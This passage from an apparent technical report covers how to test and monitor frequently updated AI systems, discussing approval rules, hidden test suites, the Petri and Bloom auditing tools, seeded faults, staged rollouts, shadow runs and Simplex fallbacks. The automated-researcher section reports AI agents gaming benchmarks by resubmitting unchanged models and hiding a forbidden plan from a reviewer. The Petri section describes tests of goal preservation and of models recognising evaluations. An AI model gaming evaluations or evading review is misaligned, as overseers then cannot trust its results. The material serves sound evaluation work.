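| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version let through nearly nine harmful updates. Comparing updates with the original version prevented most of the resulting decline but did badly in the second simulation. Once the software had improved, a worse version could still look acceptable beside the original, and the rule approved about 42 updates, many of which reversed earlier gains. Using a fixed approved version to detect drift has the same weakness if the system has improved a lot since its last full review.

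The rule in the last row did well in both simulations. It compares each candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. Because a candidate has to pass every comparison, each comparison can use the same error rate without making bad approvals more likely.

The rule also limits errors over time. Small risks add up over many updates, so Feng and colleagues set an error budget. In their simulations, it allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test has dropped out of the window. With an infinitely long window, the rule would never recover any of its budget and would eventually approve almost nothing.

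The window has to suit how fast the system changes. The invoice agent goes through 15 updates in two and a half hours, so the same budget could permit almost two bad approvals a day. Spreading the budget of 0.2 over a day's 144 updates leaves each test a 0.14% chance of approving a bad update. By the previous section's formula, a test that reliable needs about 285 trials per update to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, compared with 100 for a test with a 10% chance of missing it.

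Under a second version of the rule, the manufacturer earns extra budget whenever an update proves better than the best version so far. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward every approval, because a manufacturer could then earn budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

When most updates are good, cautious testing delays improvements. In a simulation where the software kept learning from new patients, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole run with the budgeted rule, 84.0% with comparison to the last approved version, and 92.2% with no tests. All three approaches reached about the same level by the end, but with either form of testing, the software would have missed more cases in the meantime.

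A more serious limitation is that the error budgets depend on conditions staying the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, their rule approved updates that looked better only for a while. Software updated under the rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that such procedures control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Many operators update their systems because the world has changed, so this assumption often fails when they most need the rule. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. The invoice agent would go through more than 100,000 updates in two years,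 so its reviews should be far more frequent.

### How much harm does reuse do in practice?

The theory covers the worst case, and real competitors may overfit far less. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 labels for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 for a private one. If the teams had overfitted, their public scores should have been better than their private ones. Among the 50 leading submissions, the public scores were slightly worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

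Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who use the test set only to check whether their latest version scores well above their previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder's rule on their own. They ignore small changes in the score, so those changes can't mislead them.

One contest is weak evidence, and an automated optimiser would work differently from the contestants. The teams made about nine submissions each, partly because Kaggle limits how often they can submit, while the invoice agent produces nine updates in 90 minutes. People also get ideas from knowing the subject, such as what makes a photograph blurred. A program that searches for edits using only the score has no such knowledge to draw on, and it will act on small gains unless someone programs it to ignore them. It is therefore likely to behave more like the random-list attack than like a Kaggle team.

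Meta's data agent from the previous section shows how weak the mathematical guarantee becomes at this pace. Its developers ran a benchmark of 519 questions 574 times in 52 days. If every run had given a pass or fail that influenced the next change, the 2^*H* formula would guarantee the measured accuracy only to within 63 percentage points, which is too wide a margin to be useful. The scores may still be accurate, but confidence in them has to come from how the developers used the results or from a check on new questions.

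### Systems that learn from their own tests

All these formulas assume that a test reveals only its verdict. A system that keeps learning from experience during a test can also remember the questions. Suppose the invoice agent's suite includes a fake supplier called Northfield, whose invoices are always fraudulent. After one session, the agent could write a note never to pay Northfield. It would then pass that case every time without getting better at recognising other frauds. Counting passes and failures cannot correct for this, because the note contains the answer. Some of the improvement in *Learning on the Job* may also come from remembering particular tasks rather than from general skill, since its agent met the same tasks repeatedly.

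Testing a copy with learning switched off, as recommended for probes, solves most of the problem only if nothing from the copy reaches the original system. The operator should delete the copy's memory after the test and keep its logs out of any training data. Explanations of failures can also pass information back. "Failed because it paid an unverified account" could become a new line in the prompt, while "failed" alone reveals only one bit. These explanations are often the most useful product of a test, so it makes sense to give them for an open practice suite and withhold them for the hidden one.

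### Hidden, rotating and retired suites

Keeping a suite hidden slows overfitting but doesn't prevent it, because developers still learn something about the tests from each verdict. Renggli and colleagues separate the team that supplies the test cases from the developers who submit new versions. Once a suite has been used for as many verdicts as its size allows, their system, ease.ml/ci, prompts for a new one and releases the old one to the developers, who can still use its labeled examples to develop later versions.

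At a tolerance of 5 points, a suite of 6,279 labels lasts a month with one update a day. At Cursor's fastest pace, it would last just under a week, and the invoice agent would use it up in 5 hours and 20 minutes. The operator can make the suite last longer by reporting only failures, or by letting the optimiser work on the practice suite and sending only its best candidate to the hidden suite each day.

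*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system that determines which suite to replace. It measures the gap between a model's results on the practice suite and on the hidden suite. If the gap is large, the developers have overfitted to the practice suite and need another. The system can't measure the gap between the hidden suite and real use, so it calculates an upper limit on that gap from the number of verdicts given, and calls for a new hidden suite when the limit is too high. It gives developers one of five signals, which is more informative than a pass or fail but requires more labels. By the same counting of histories, each update uses up 322 labels at a tolerance of 5 points, instead of 139 for a pass or fail, before any of the savings the paper proposes.

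Some cases should not rotate. If the assistant once wrongly told a customer that the shop doesn't deliver to Ireland, that question should be in every future run, and developers can safely know it. A pass shows that this fault has not come back. Only fresh cases can show how often the assistant is wrong about delivery in general, so the two groups should have separate scores. New cases may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so the operator should run the approved version on them too, as with a new grader.

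## Can AI systems write and run new tests as fast as the tested system changes?

The invoice agent could use up a hidden test suite within hours, much faster than people can write another. A fixed suite also covers only problems somebody has already thought of, while an update can create new ones. According to Anthropic, evaluation questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Developers have therefore begun to use AI models to write tests, run them and grade the results.

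### From an update to a permanent test

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a tool for issuing store credit. The shop's suite checks that the assistant never refunds more than $200 without a person's approval, but no case mentions store credit. An automated tester could fill the gap in five steps:

1. A program shows a language model the new tool's description and the shop's rules, and asks what could now go wrong. One possibility is that the assistant uses store credit to get around the refund limit.
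2. The model writes scenarios. In one, a customer returning a $350 coat doesn't want to wait for approval and asks for two credits of $175.
3. Another model plays the customer in conversations with a copy of the assistant.
4. A rule or a grader checks the transcripts. A rule that looks at each payment separately would pass the two credits, so it has to add them up.
5. The program repeats any scenario that failed. If the failure recurs, the scenario joins the permanent suite.

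The program should also run the failed scenario on the approved version. If that version fails too, the fault predates the update, and rolling back the update won't fix it.

Flagged failures need confirmation because a tester that runs many conversations will wrongly flag many good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure, and the grader catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts. It will flag 9 real failures and about 20 false ones. A person can read 29 transcripts after one update, but the invoice agent's 144 daily updates would produce more than 4,000 a day. If a second grader with the same error rates checked the 29 transcripts, 8 real failures and probably no false ones would remain, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first grader's.

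### Petri

Petri is an open-source tool that runs and grades such conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes three roles, each played by a language model: the auditor conducts the test, the target is the model under test, and the judge grades the transcript. The user supplies a seed instruction, usually a paragraph in plain English describing the situation to create. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks the target for investment advice. The target can read a file saying that from tomorrow it must recommend high-risk investments to all clients because they bring in more fees. The test checks whether the target acts to preserve its current goals.

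From this paragraph, the auditor writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and the results they return. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dozens of qualities, such as sycophancy and deception of the user. It has to pick out quotations from the transcript before it writes its summary, which Anthropic found made it much less likely to invent details.

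Petri starts from a scenario, so a person or another program has to read the update and decide what to test. In 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one seed instruction into many variants. Newer models may be better at inventing scenarios.

Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, now develops Petri. The most useful addition for testing a changing system is an add-on called Dish. According to Anthropic, Dish can run the target with its real standing instructions and its harness (the software that normally surrounds it), so the test also covers harness updates.

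Petri's judge is fairly consistent. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same ranking both times. But Anthropic warns that the judge sometimes flags harmless behaviour and misses subtle misbehaviour, and recommends that people read a sample of transcripts.

The auditor can cause false findings too. Early versions sometimes pressed the target until it misbehaved. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor asked leading questions about which authorities should be told, so the tests measured obedience rather than initiative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a particularly unreliable auditor. It confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

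Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends first checking for runs in which the auditor failed or got stuck in a loop, and discarding or repeating them. It also recommends comparing versions by the difference in their scores, because the absolute scores are poorly calibrated.

A lack of misbehavior can also mislead. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A classifier made the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and people revised the seed instructions. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it was now less obvious. If an operator switched to the new scenarios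 halfway through a comparison, the updated system could look safer even if its behavior had not changed.

### Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that measures how often one known behaviour occurs, whereas Petri explores a wide range of behaviour. The user describes the behaviour, with example transcripts if available, and Bloom then runs four stages. The first model works out what the behaviour involves and how it might appear. The next writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the target. A third model runs the conversations and simulates the replies of any tools. Finally, a judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

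Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the judge's scores with their own. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using these two models' mistakes, which probably raised the correlations. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each, so an operator still has to calibrate the judge on the behaviour that matters to them.

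Bloom normally writes new scenarios every time it runs. That helps it find new problems, but a difference in results between two versions of a system could then come from the scenarios rather than from a change in the system. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the current edition, which generates scenarios with a separate command and stores them, so an operator can use the same ones on both versions. The conversations will still differ, because the auditor responds to what the target says. For tests with a single question and answer, Bloom can also keep the exact wording of the question the same.

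Scenarios that produce the behaviour only some of the time are the hardest to turn into permanent tests. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, those with middling average scores varied most between runs. Such a scenario can reveal a real weakness, but one pass after an update doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

Neither tool replaces tests that have known answers. Gupta and colleagues warn against using Bloom to check whether code works or a maths solution is right, because the judge may not be able to verify either. The shop would need to give the judge its delivery policy, or the judge could accept the false claim about Ireland.

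### How long an automated audit takes

Writing a new test can be quick. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building one experiment by hand, and a few months later recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They already knew what they wanted the second time, so the comparison overstates how much time Petri saves. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to design, refine and generate four sets of tests with Bloom.

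Running the tests takes longer. Petri now has more than 170 built-in seed instructions, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* estimates that a full run, with up to 30 turns per conversation, takes a few hours. A full run might just fit between two Cursor updates at their fastest pace, but it is far too slow for the invoice agent.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that, under matched conditions, Petri used an average of 717,000 tokens and SimpleAudit, a lighter tool, used 422,000. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, testing all 144 daily versions of the invoice agent would cost about $516 a day with Petri and $304 with SimpleAudit. Petri's full set would cost far more, because a single transcript can contain tens of thousands of tokens.

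A weaker auditor would be cheaper, but advice on auditor strength conflicts. Meridian Labs says that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. SimpleAudit's documentation, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, warns that too strong an auditor can push even the safer model's score down to the minimum, which hides the difference between models. Both problems can occur, so an operator can test the approved version alongside a copy with a known fault and choose an auditor that gives the two clearly different scores.

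A full audit of the invoice agent after every update isn't feasible, but the tester can run a few targeted conversations. Suppose a rewrite adds a note that a certain bank account belongs to a regular supplier. A fixed test suite has no case about that account, but a tester that reads the note can immediately write one and check whether the agent would pay the account without verifying it. To find out whether the note is true, the tester also needs access to the company's supplier register. If the conversations are short and run in parallel, they could finish within ten minutes, and broader audits could run overnight.

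### What automated researchers show about checking

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar loop, in which AI agents proposed and tested ways to train models out of ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. In one experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours, with Petri scoring the results. That is roughly one set every 70 minutes, which is fast enough for nightly updates but not for the invoice agent.

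The main experiments used smaller open models and groups of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, the agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. An operator who lets a program optimise a system should therefore measure each important property in several ways.

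A monitor searched all 1,601 runs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. In others, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission. A gate can prevent this by refusing any version whose hash it has already tested, or by combining the results of all attempts.

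The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed suspected cases, so it may have accepted the agents' excuses. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

The agents also had nothing to optimise where no benchmark existed. As future work, Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation that reliably triggers that failure. This would be close to the last step of the shop's loop. Bloom can start from example transcripts, but that provides only part of what is needed.

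### Shared blind spots and too much trust

An AI tester may miss the same problems as the system it tests. If both models learned from similar data, the tester may never produce the input that breaks the system, or the AI judge may accept the faulty answer as normal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that do safety research. Some of that research involves loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, so even if no agent sabotages the work, people and agents could miss the same systematic errors and become confident in an unsafe system.

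There is slight evidence that judges favour models from their own developer. In Anthropic's comparison of five judges, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misbehaviour than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other developers' models. The two judges whose scores agreed most closely were both versions of Claude, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between judges from different developers.

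People can make this worse by trusting the test agent too much. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways engineers might accept an agent's work without enough scrutiny. They might accept its choice of what to test, its expected answers or its summary of the results, or assume that it will ask for help when it needs to. In Enoiu's example, the requirements for an industrial control system change. One agent rewrites the tests and asks a second agent to check how the inputs interact. The second agent reports no failures, but it has checked only single interactions. A third agent notices that an important scenario is still untested, but the summary doesn't mention this.

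At the shop, for example, an agent could easily rewrite the delivery tests after a change in delivery prices and drop the question about Ireland without anyone noticing, because every new test passes. One safeguard is to let the agent add permanent cases but require a person's approval before it removes or changes one. Enoiu also suggests that agents record each test's goal, the claim it supports, and the reasons and evidence for that claim, so that an engineer can challenge them.

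The twelve categories come from theory, and Enoiu has no data on how often any of them occurs. The proposed studies would measure how often engineers challenge an agent's output, inspect its evidence or notice that a test no longer serves its purpose. If a reviewer approves all of several hundred generated tests, the tests may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them.

### Testing the tester with seeded faults

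An operator can measure what a tester misses by planting faults and counting how many the tester finds. In ordinary software, programmers call this mutation testing. A program inserts small errors into the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and checks whether any test fails. If the tests catch 80 of 100 errors, the other 20 show where to add more tests.

The operator can plant faults in copies of an AI system by deleting the instruction about medicine warnings, adding a false note to the memory or connecting a tool that lacks the refund limit. The tester should examine these copies without knowing which faults they contain. It should also examine unaltered copies, because otherwise a tester that always reports a fault would score 100%. If it finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from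 about 46% to 88%.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Bloom. They used instructions to give Claude models ten odd habits, such as flattering users or becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. For each habit, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the plain one, and repeated the experiment three times. Neither the model conducting the conversations nor the judge could see the instruction that caused the habit. Bloom clearly told the two models apart for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the plain model promoted itself about as often.

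Nine out of ten is encouraging for measuring known faults. But Bloom's users gave it the same description of each habit that the altered model received, so the result doesn't show how often Bloom or Petri would find a fault that nobody had described. Habits created by a direct instruction may also be more obvious than a weakness that builds up over many updates.

The choice of tester also mattered. In a later experiment with some of the same habits, GPT-5 conducted the conversations instead of Claude Opus 4.1. With GPT-5, the altered and plain models' average scores for growing cheerfulness differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points with the other testers. Changing the tester could therefore hide an existing fault.

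Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Enoiu recommends using versions of a system with known faults that arose naturally. An operator should therefore keep every version that caused an incident and run new testers on it. Enoiu also cites research on ordinary software in which automatically generated tests were often more efficient than tests written by experienced engineers but found fewer natural faults. A review of those studies dates from 2022, so today's AI testers may do better.

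### Adding a tester from another developer

Petri lets the user choose a different model for each role, so Claude can audit a model from OpenAI while a third company's model acts as judge. A second tester helps only if it finds faults that the first one misses, and the same planted faults can show whether it does. Here are hypothetical results for two testers and 20 faults:

| | Tester B finds it | Tester B misses it | Total |
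|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A finds it | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Tester A misses it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Tester A misses 6 of the 20 faults (30%) and Tester B misses 8 (40%). If their misses were unrelated, about 2.4 faults (12%) would get past both testers. Five do, which suggests that the testers tend to miss the same kinds of faults, although 20 faults are too few to be sure. Adding Tester B raises the number found from 14 to only 15. A tester with a lower detection rate could be a better addition if it found more of the six faults that Tester A missed. A person can also study the five faults that neither tester finds and write seed instructions for similar cases.

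### When a test reaches real systems

Large-scale automated testing can cause harm. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Most tests of an office assistant are less dangerous than tests of hacking skill, and no real tool has to run when an auditor simulates the tools' replies. Tests with working tools need isolation, with mock accounts, no real passwords and no unnecessary network access. If the invoice agent's operator ran 100 trials after each update, it would start 14,400 a day and pass 141,000 within ten days. Nobody can watch that many trials, so the isolation has to work without supervision.

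## What limits the harm while a change is still untested?

Even a fast tester takes time to report. Until it does, the operator can either delay the update or release it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Releasing it early exposes users to any faults until it is withdrawn.

### Hold or withdraw

To hold an update, a program takes a snapshot of the changed system, tests it and, if it passes, promotes that same snapshot to live use. Suppose the invoice agent's working copy keeps learning during a two-hour test. If the program then promotes the working copy instead of the snapshot, users get 12 untested rewrites. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a holding design for agents that improve themselves. The design produces one release candidate at a time, counts its negative and positive flips, and then promotes or discards it.

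In the other design, the update goes live immediately and a monitor tracks its performance. If the measurements get worse, the operator restores the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. This gets good updates to users without delay, but it also exposes users to every bad update before anyone has detected the problem.

Holding back an untested change can do more harm than it prevents. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a program that can retrain a prediction model, alert a person or roll back. Every retrained model has to pass a two-stage trial before it takes over. They scored the program on 13 streams of data by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the trial, and with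 it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. But this score treats all errors alike. A $50,000 payment to a fraudster would count the same as a misfiled invoice, so the result is a poor guide for systems in which a few errors do most of the harm.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded a simulated robot's skills over six rounds, either immediately or after a series of checks and trials, and measured safety separately from task completion. The robot completed 72.9% of its tasks with immediate upgrades and 67.4% with the checks. But by the last round, unsafe activations had reached 60% with immediate upgrades, while the checks let none through. The upgrades included deliberately harmful ones, so ordinary upgrades are probably unsafe much less often.

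An operator can use different designs for different kinds of change. The invoice agent could start using a new note about filing headings immediately, because someone can refile a misfiled invoice, but wait to use any note about a bank account until that note passes its tests.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged rollout, a program gives the new version to a small random share of users and keeps everyone else on the old one. If the measurements stay good, it raises the share in steps. The expected harm from a bad update is:

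additional failures = uses per day × added failure rate × share of users × days until withdrawal

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day, an update makes it fail on an extra 0.1% of them, and the operator withdraws the update after 4 days. Releasing the update to all requests causes 4,000 extra failures, while releasing it to 1% of them causes 40.

The second figure is too optimistic, because a 1% rollout gathers evidence a hundred times more slowly. Say the assistant used to fail on 1% of requests and now fails on 1.1%. By the earlier formula for a known success rate, with the same error rates, a test needs about 88,000 uses to detect the difference. Those 88,000 uses include about 88 additional failures, whether the operator collects them in two hours or in nine days. A small rollout saves failures only during delays that don't depend on the number of uses. For example, customers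 might take four days to discover and report a wrong answer:

| Share of users | Time to collect 88,000 uses | Time until withdrawal | Additional failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 hours | 4.1 days | about 4,090 |
| 10% | 21 hours | 4.9 days | about 490 |
| 1% | 8.8 days | 12.8 days | about 130 |

Starting the rollout with 10% of users instead of 100% prevents 3,600 failures and adds less than a day. Reducing the share further to 1% prevents another 360 and adds eight days, during which 99% of users would be waiting for the update if it were good. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes an algorithm that makes this choice repeatedly, setting the speed and scope of the rollout based on the results so far and the operator's tolerance for risk.

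Detection can be very fast if each failure leaves a record. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes rollouts at Netflix that compare a small group on the new version with a control group on the old one. Both groups use the service at the same time, so an evening rush affects them equally. The test compares the whole range of results as well as the average, because an update can make the slowest playback starts much slower without changing the average. The test took about 65 seconds to detect an update that delayed playback, and 11 seconds to detect another that stopped playback on several devices. The previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

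An AI assistant's operator will rarely have such a clear signal of failure. Netflix logs every successful start, but a false answer about delivery to Ireland looks like any other answer in the assistant's log. Even Netflix takes longer to detect problems on devices that few people use.

Staged rollouts work well for a new model or prompt that many users share. But the invoice agent would go through more than 1,800 rewrites during a 12.8-day rollout, so a rollout that slow could never test any one of them.

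### Running the new version unseen

The operator can also test the new version on real requests without giving its answers to any users. In shadow mode, a program sends a copy of each live request to the new version and records its output, but users get only the old version's answers. The new version needs a separate copy of the memory, and its tools must only simulate actions. Otherwise, the invoice agent's shadow would pay every supplier a second time. The program then uses the same rules and graders as in any other test to compare the two sets of outputs.

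*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, places shadow mode after offline tests and simulations and before a limited rollout. It recommends full release only after the operator has tested the monitoring and the rollback. Zhou suggests shadow runs for high-risk uses of clinical assistants, partly because real users ask things that the test writers never thought of. In the robot experiments by Qin and colleagues, shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed.

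In shadow mode, the new version's decisions don't affect what happens next. If the shop's new assistant asks for an order number, the customer never sees the question and answers whatever the old assistant asked. From the second message on, the new assistant is responding to a conversation it wouldn't have had. Shadow mode is therefore more informative for single decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, than for long tasks. It also requires a second run for every request that the program copies.

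### Monitoring that people can read at any time

Once an update is live, the harm grows until somebody notices. The operator therefore wants to check the failure rate constantly, which rules out an ordinary test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a method that allows constant checking:

1. Before release, measure the failure rate on labelled cases and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
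2. After release, recalculate a lower limit for the average failure rate so far whenever new labels arrive.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

The lower limits in the second step come from a confidence sequence, a series of limits with, for example, a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong. This lets the operator check the results after every request, but it makes the limits wider and the alarms slower.

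The tolerance keeps harmless changes from setting off the alarm. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a tolerance of 5 points and 1,000 labelled cases, which put the upper limit about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The alarm therefore required strong evidence that errors had risen by about 7.5 points. Smaller regressions would never trigger it, and those just above the threshold would take a long time to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) confirms for a related method that the expected delay grows as the harm shrinks.

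Averaging from the day of release delays detection further. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of its first 10,000 requests, and an update raises the rate to 15%. The running average reaches 10% only after another 10,000 requests. The monitor should therefore restart with every update, or run many tests with different starting points, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe as a way to detect sudden changes. False alarms will then recur, though at a rate the operator can control.

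*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a test martingale, a more formal name for the growing stake in Richter and colleagues' test. For each new labelled case, the program ranks how unusual the model's error is among the earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the program bets that the ranks are not equally likely. If the only change is a small shift in the mix of requests, WATCH avoids a needless alarm by giving more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new ones.

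Prinster and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changed. The table shows the average number of cases each method needed to detect the change. In the first pair of columns, the methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the second pair, they account for many possible starting points and allow, on average, one false alarm in 20,000 cases.

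| Dataset | WATCH, one start | Podkopaev and Ramdas, one start | WATCH, many starts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With one starting point, WATCH is three to five times as fast as the older method. With many starting points, most of that advantage disappears, although the older method then needs much more computing time as the data accumulate. The models were small neural networks that predicted numbers, so delays for a language model could be quite different. Prinster and colleagues have corrected a theorem behind WATCH that had omitted an assumption, and they say the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

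Both methods require labels showing which outputs were right. If the shop's staff can label 50 answers a day, 173 cases take three and a half days and 803 take sixteen. For the invoice agent, the correct label may arrive only when an unpaid supplier complains. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to a model that keeps updating itself, and replaces the labels with a signal based on the model's uncertainty. This removes the wait, but the signal would give little warning if the model had confidently learned something false.

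### Limits, and a simple system that takes over

An operator can also restrict how much damage a bad version can do before anyone detects it. Engineers who build control systems for vehicles and machines often use the Simplex design. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it was first meant for trying out new controllers and updating them while the system runs. It has three parts:

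- a high-performance controller that does the work but that nobody can guarantee to be safe;
- a simple, safe controller;
- a monitor that decides when the safe controller must take over.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The safe controller can be much less capable than the main one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, in which the safe controller only rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The invoice agent's equivalent could be a short program that pays invoices matching an order from an approved supplier and leaves the rest for a person.

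NASA used such a fallback for a neural network on a modified F-15. The network kept learning in the air so that it could help the pilot control the aircraft after damage such as a jammed tail surface. Its weights depended on what happened during the flight, so engineers couldn't test every set of weights it might reach. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues at NASA wrote that such controllers are safe to use only if engineers can properly verify and validate them. The team tested the software extensively in simulation and made sure that conventional flight software could take over.

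In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) report that the first version of this protection was inadequate. They worried most that the network would wrongly move a control surface quickly to its limit and keep it there. The first monitor switched to the conventional software when a measurement such as acceleration left a fixed range. In a simulated failure that pitched the nose up, the monitor switched at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor didn't switch.

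The team added a "floating limiter", which restricts how long the network can keep pushing in one direction. The network's commands can change at full speed within a window, but the window moves slowly. A command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the window's edge, and the limiter slows it to the window's pace. At that moment, the network stops learning and a timer starts. If the command is still at the edge a tenth to a quarter of a second later, the conventional software takes over. In the same simulated failure, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g.

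The tighter protection sometimes disconnected the network needlessly, moments after it was switched on. This happened in simulations of the most severe damage, when a pilot would most want the network's help. The problem went away when the team replaced scripted control movements with recordings of a human pilot compensating for the damage. The team also set different limits for normal flight, the moments after a failure and the period after the aircraft had settled.

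The invoice agent could have the same trouble with a fixed limit. If its monitor stops payments once losses reach $10,000, many more bad payments may already be on their way. A cap on the rate of change acts sooner. Suppose the agent can add at most two bank accounts a day and pay each one at most $500 in its first week. Even if every account it adds in a week belongs to a fraudster, the loss that week is at most $7,000. However, an honest new supplier with a large invoice also has to wait or ask for a person's approval. When the agent hits a cap, it should also stop rewriting its memory, as the F-15's network stopped learning, or the fault may keep spreading.

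NASA had a trusted flight controller and a model of the forces on the aircraft. An operator can prove that a program of a few dozen lines never pays an unknown account, but can't prove that an earlier version of a language model is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. Its examples are robots and F-16s, whose movements a program can predict well enough to check. No comparable model predicts what a customer will do after reading a misleading answer. Simplex therefore suits an AI system's measurable actions, such as payments, better than its conversations, where the usual fallback is a handover to a person.

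The operator also has to decide when the main system may take back control. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead retrain the neural controller after an unsafe move and then let it take over again. The invoice agent should take back control only after a new snapshot passes the full suite, since a repair is another untested update.

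### Rollback

Restoring an earlier version takes more than changing the model's name in a settings file. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback, because a model depends on the data processing and search indexes that went with it. An agent's memory may also have changed format since, so the old version can't read it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that covers memory, tool versions and request routing.

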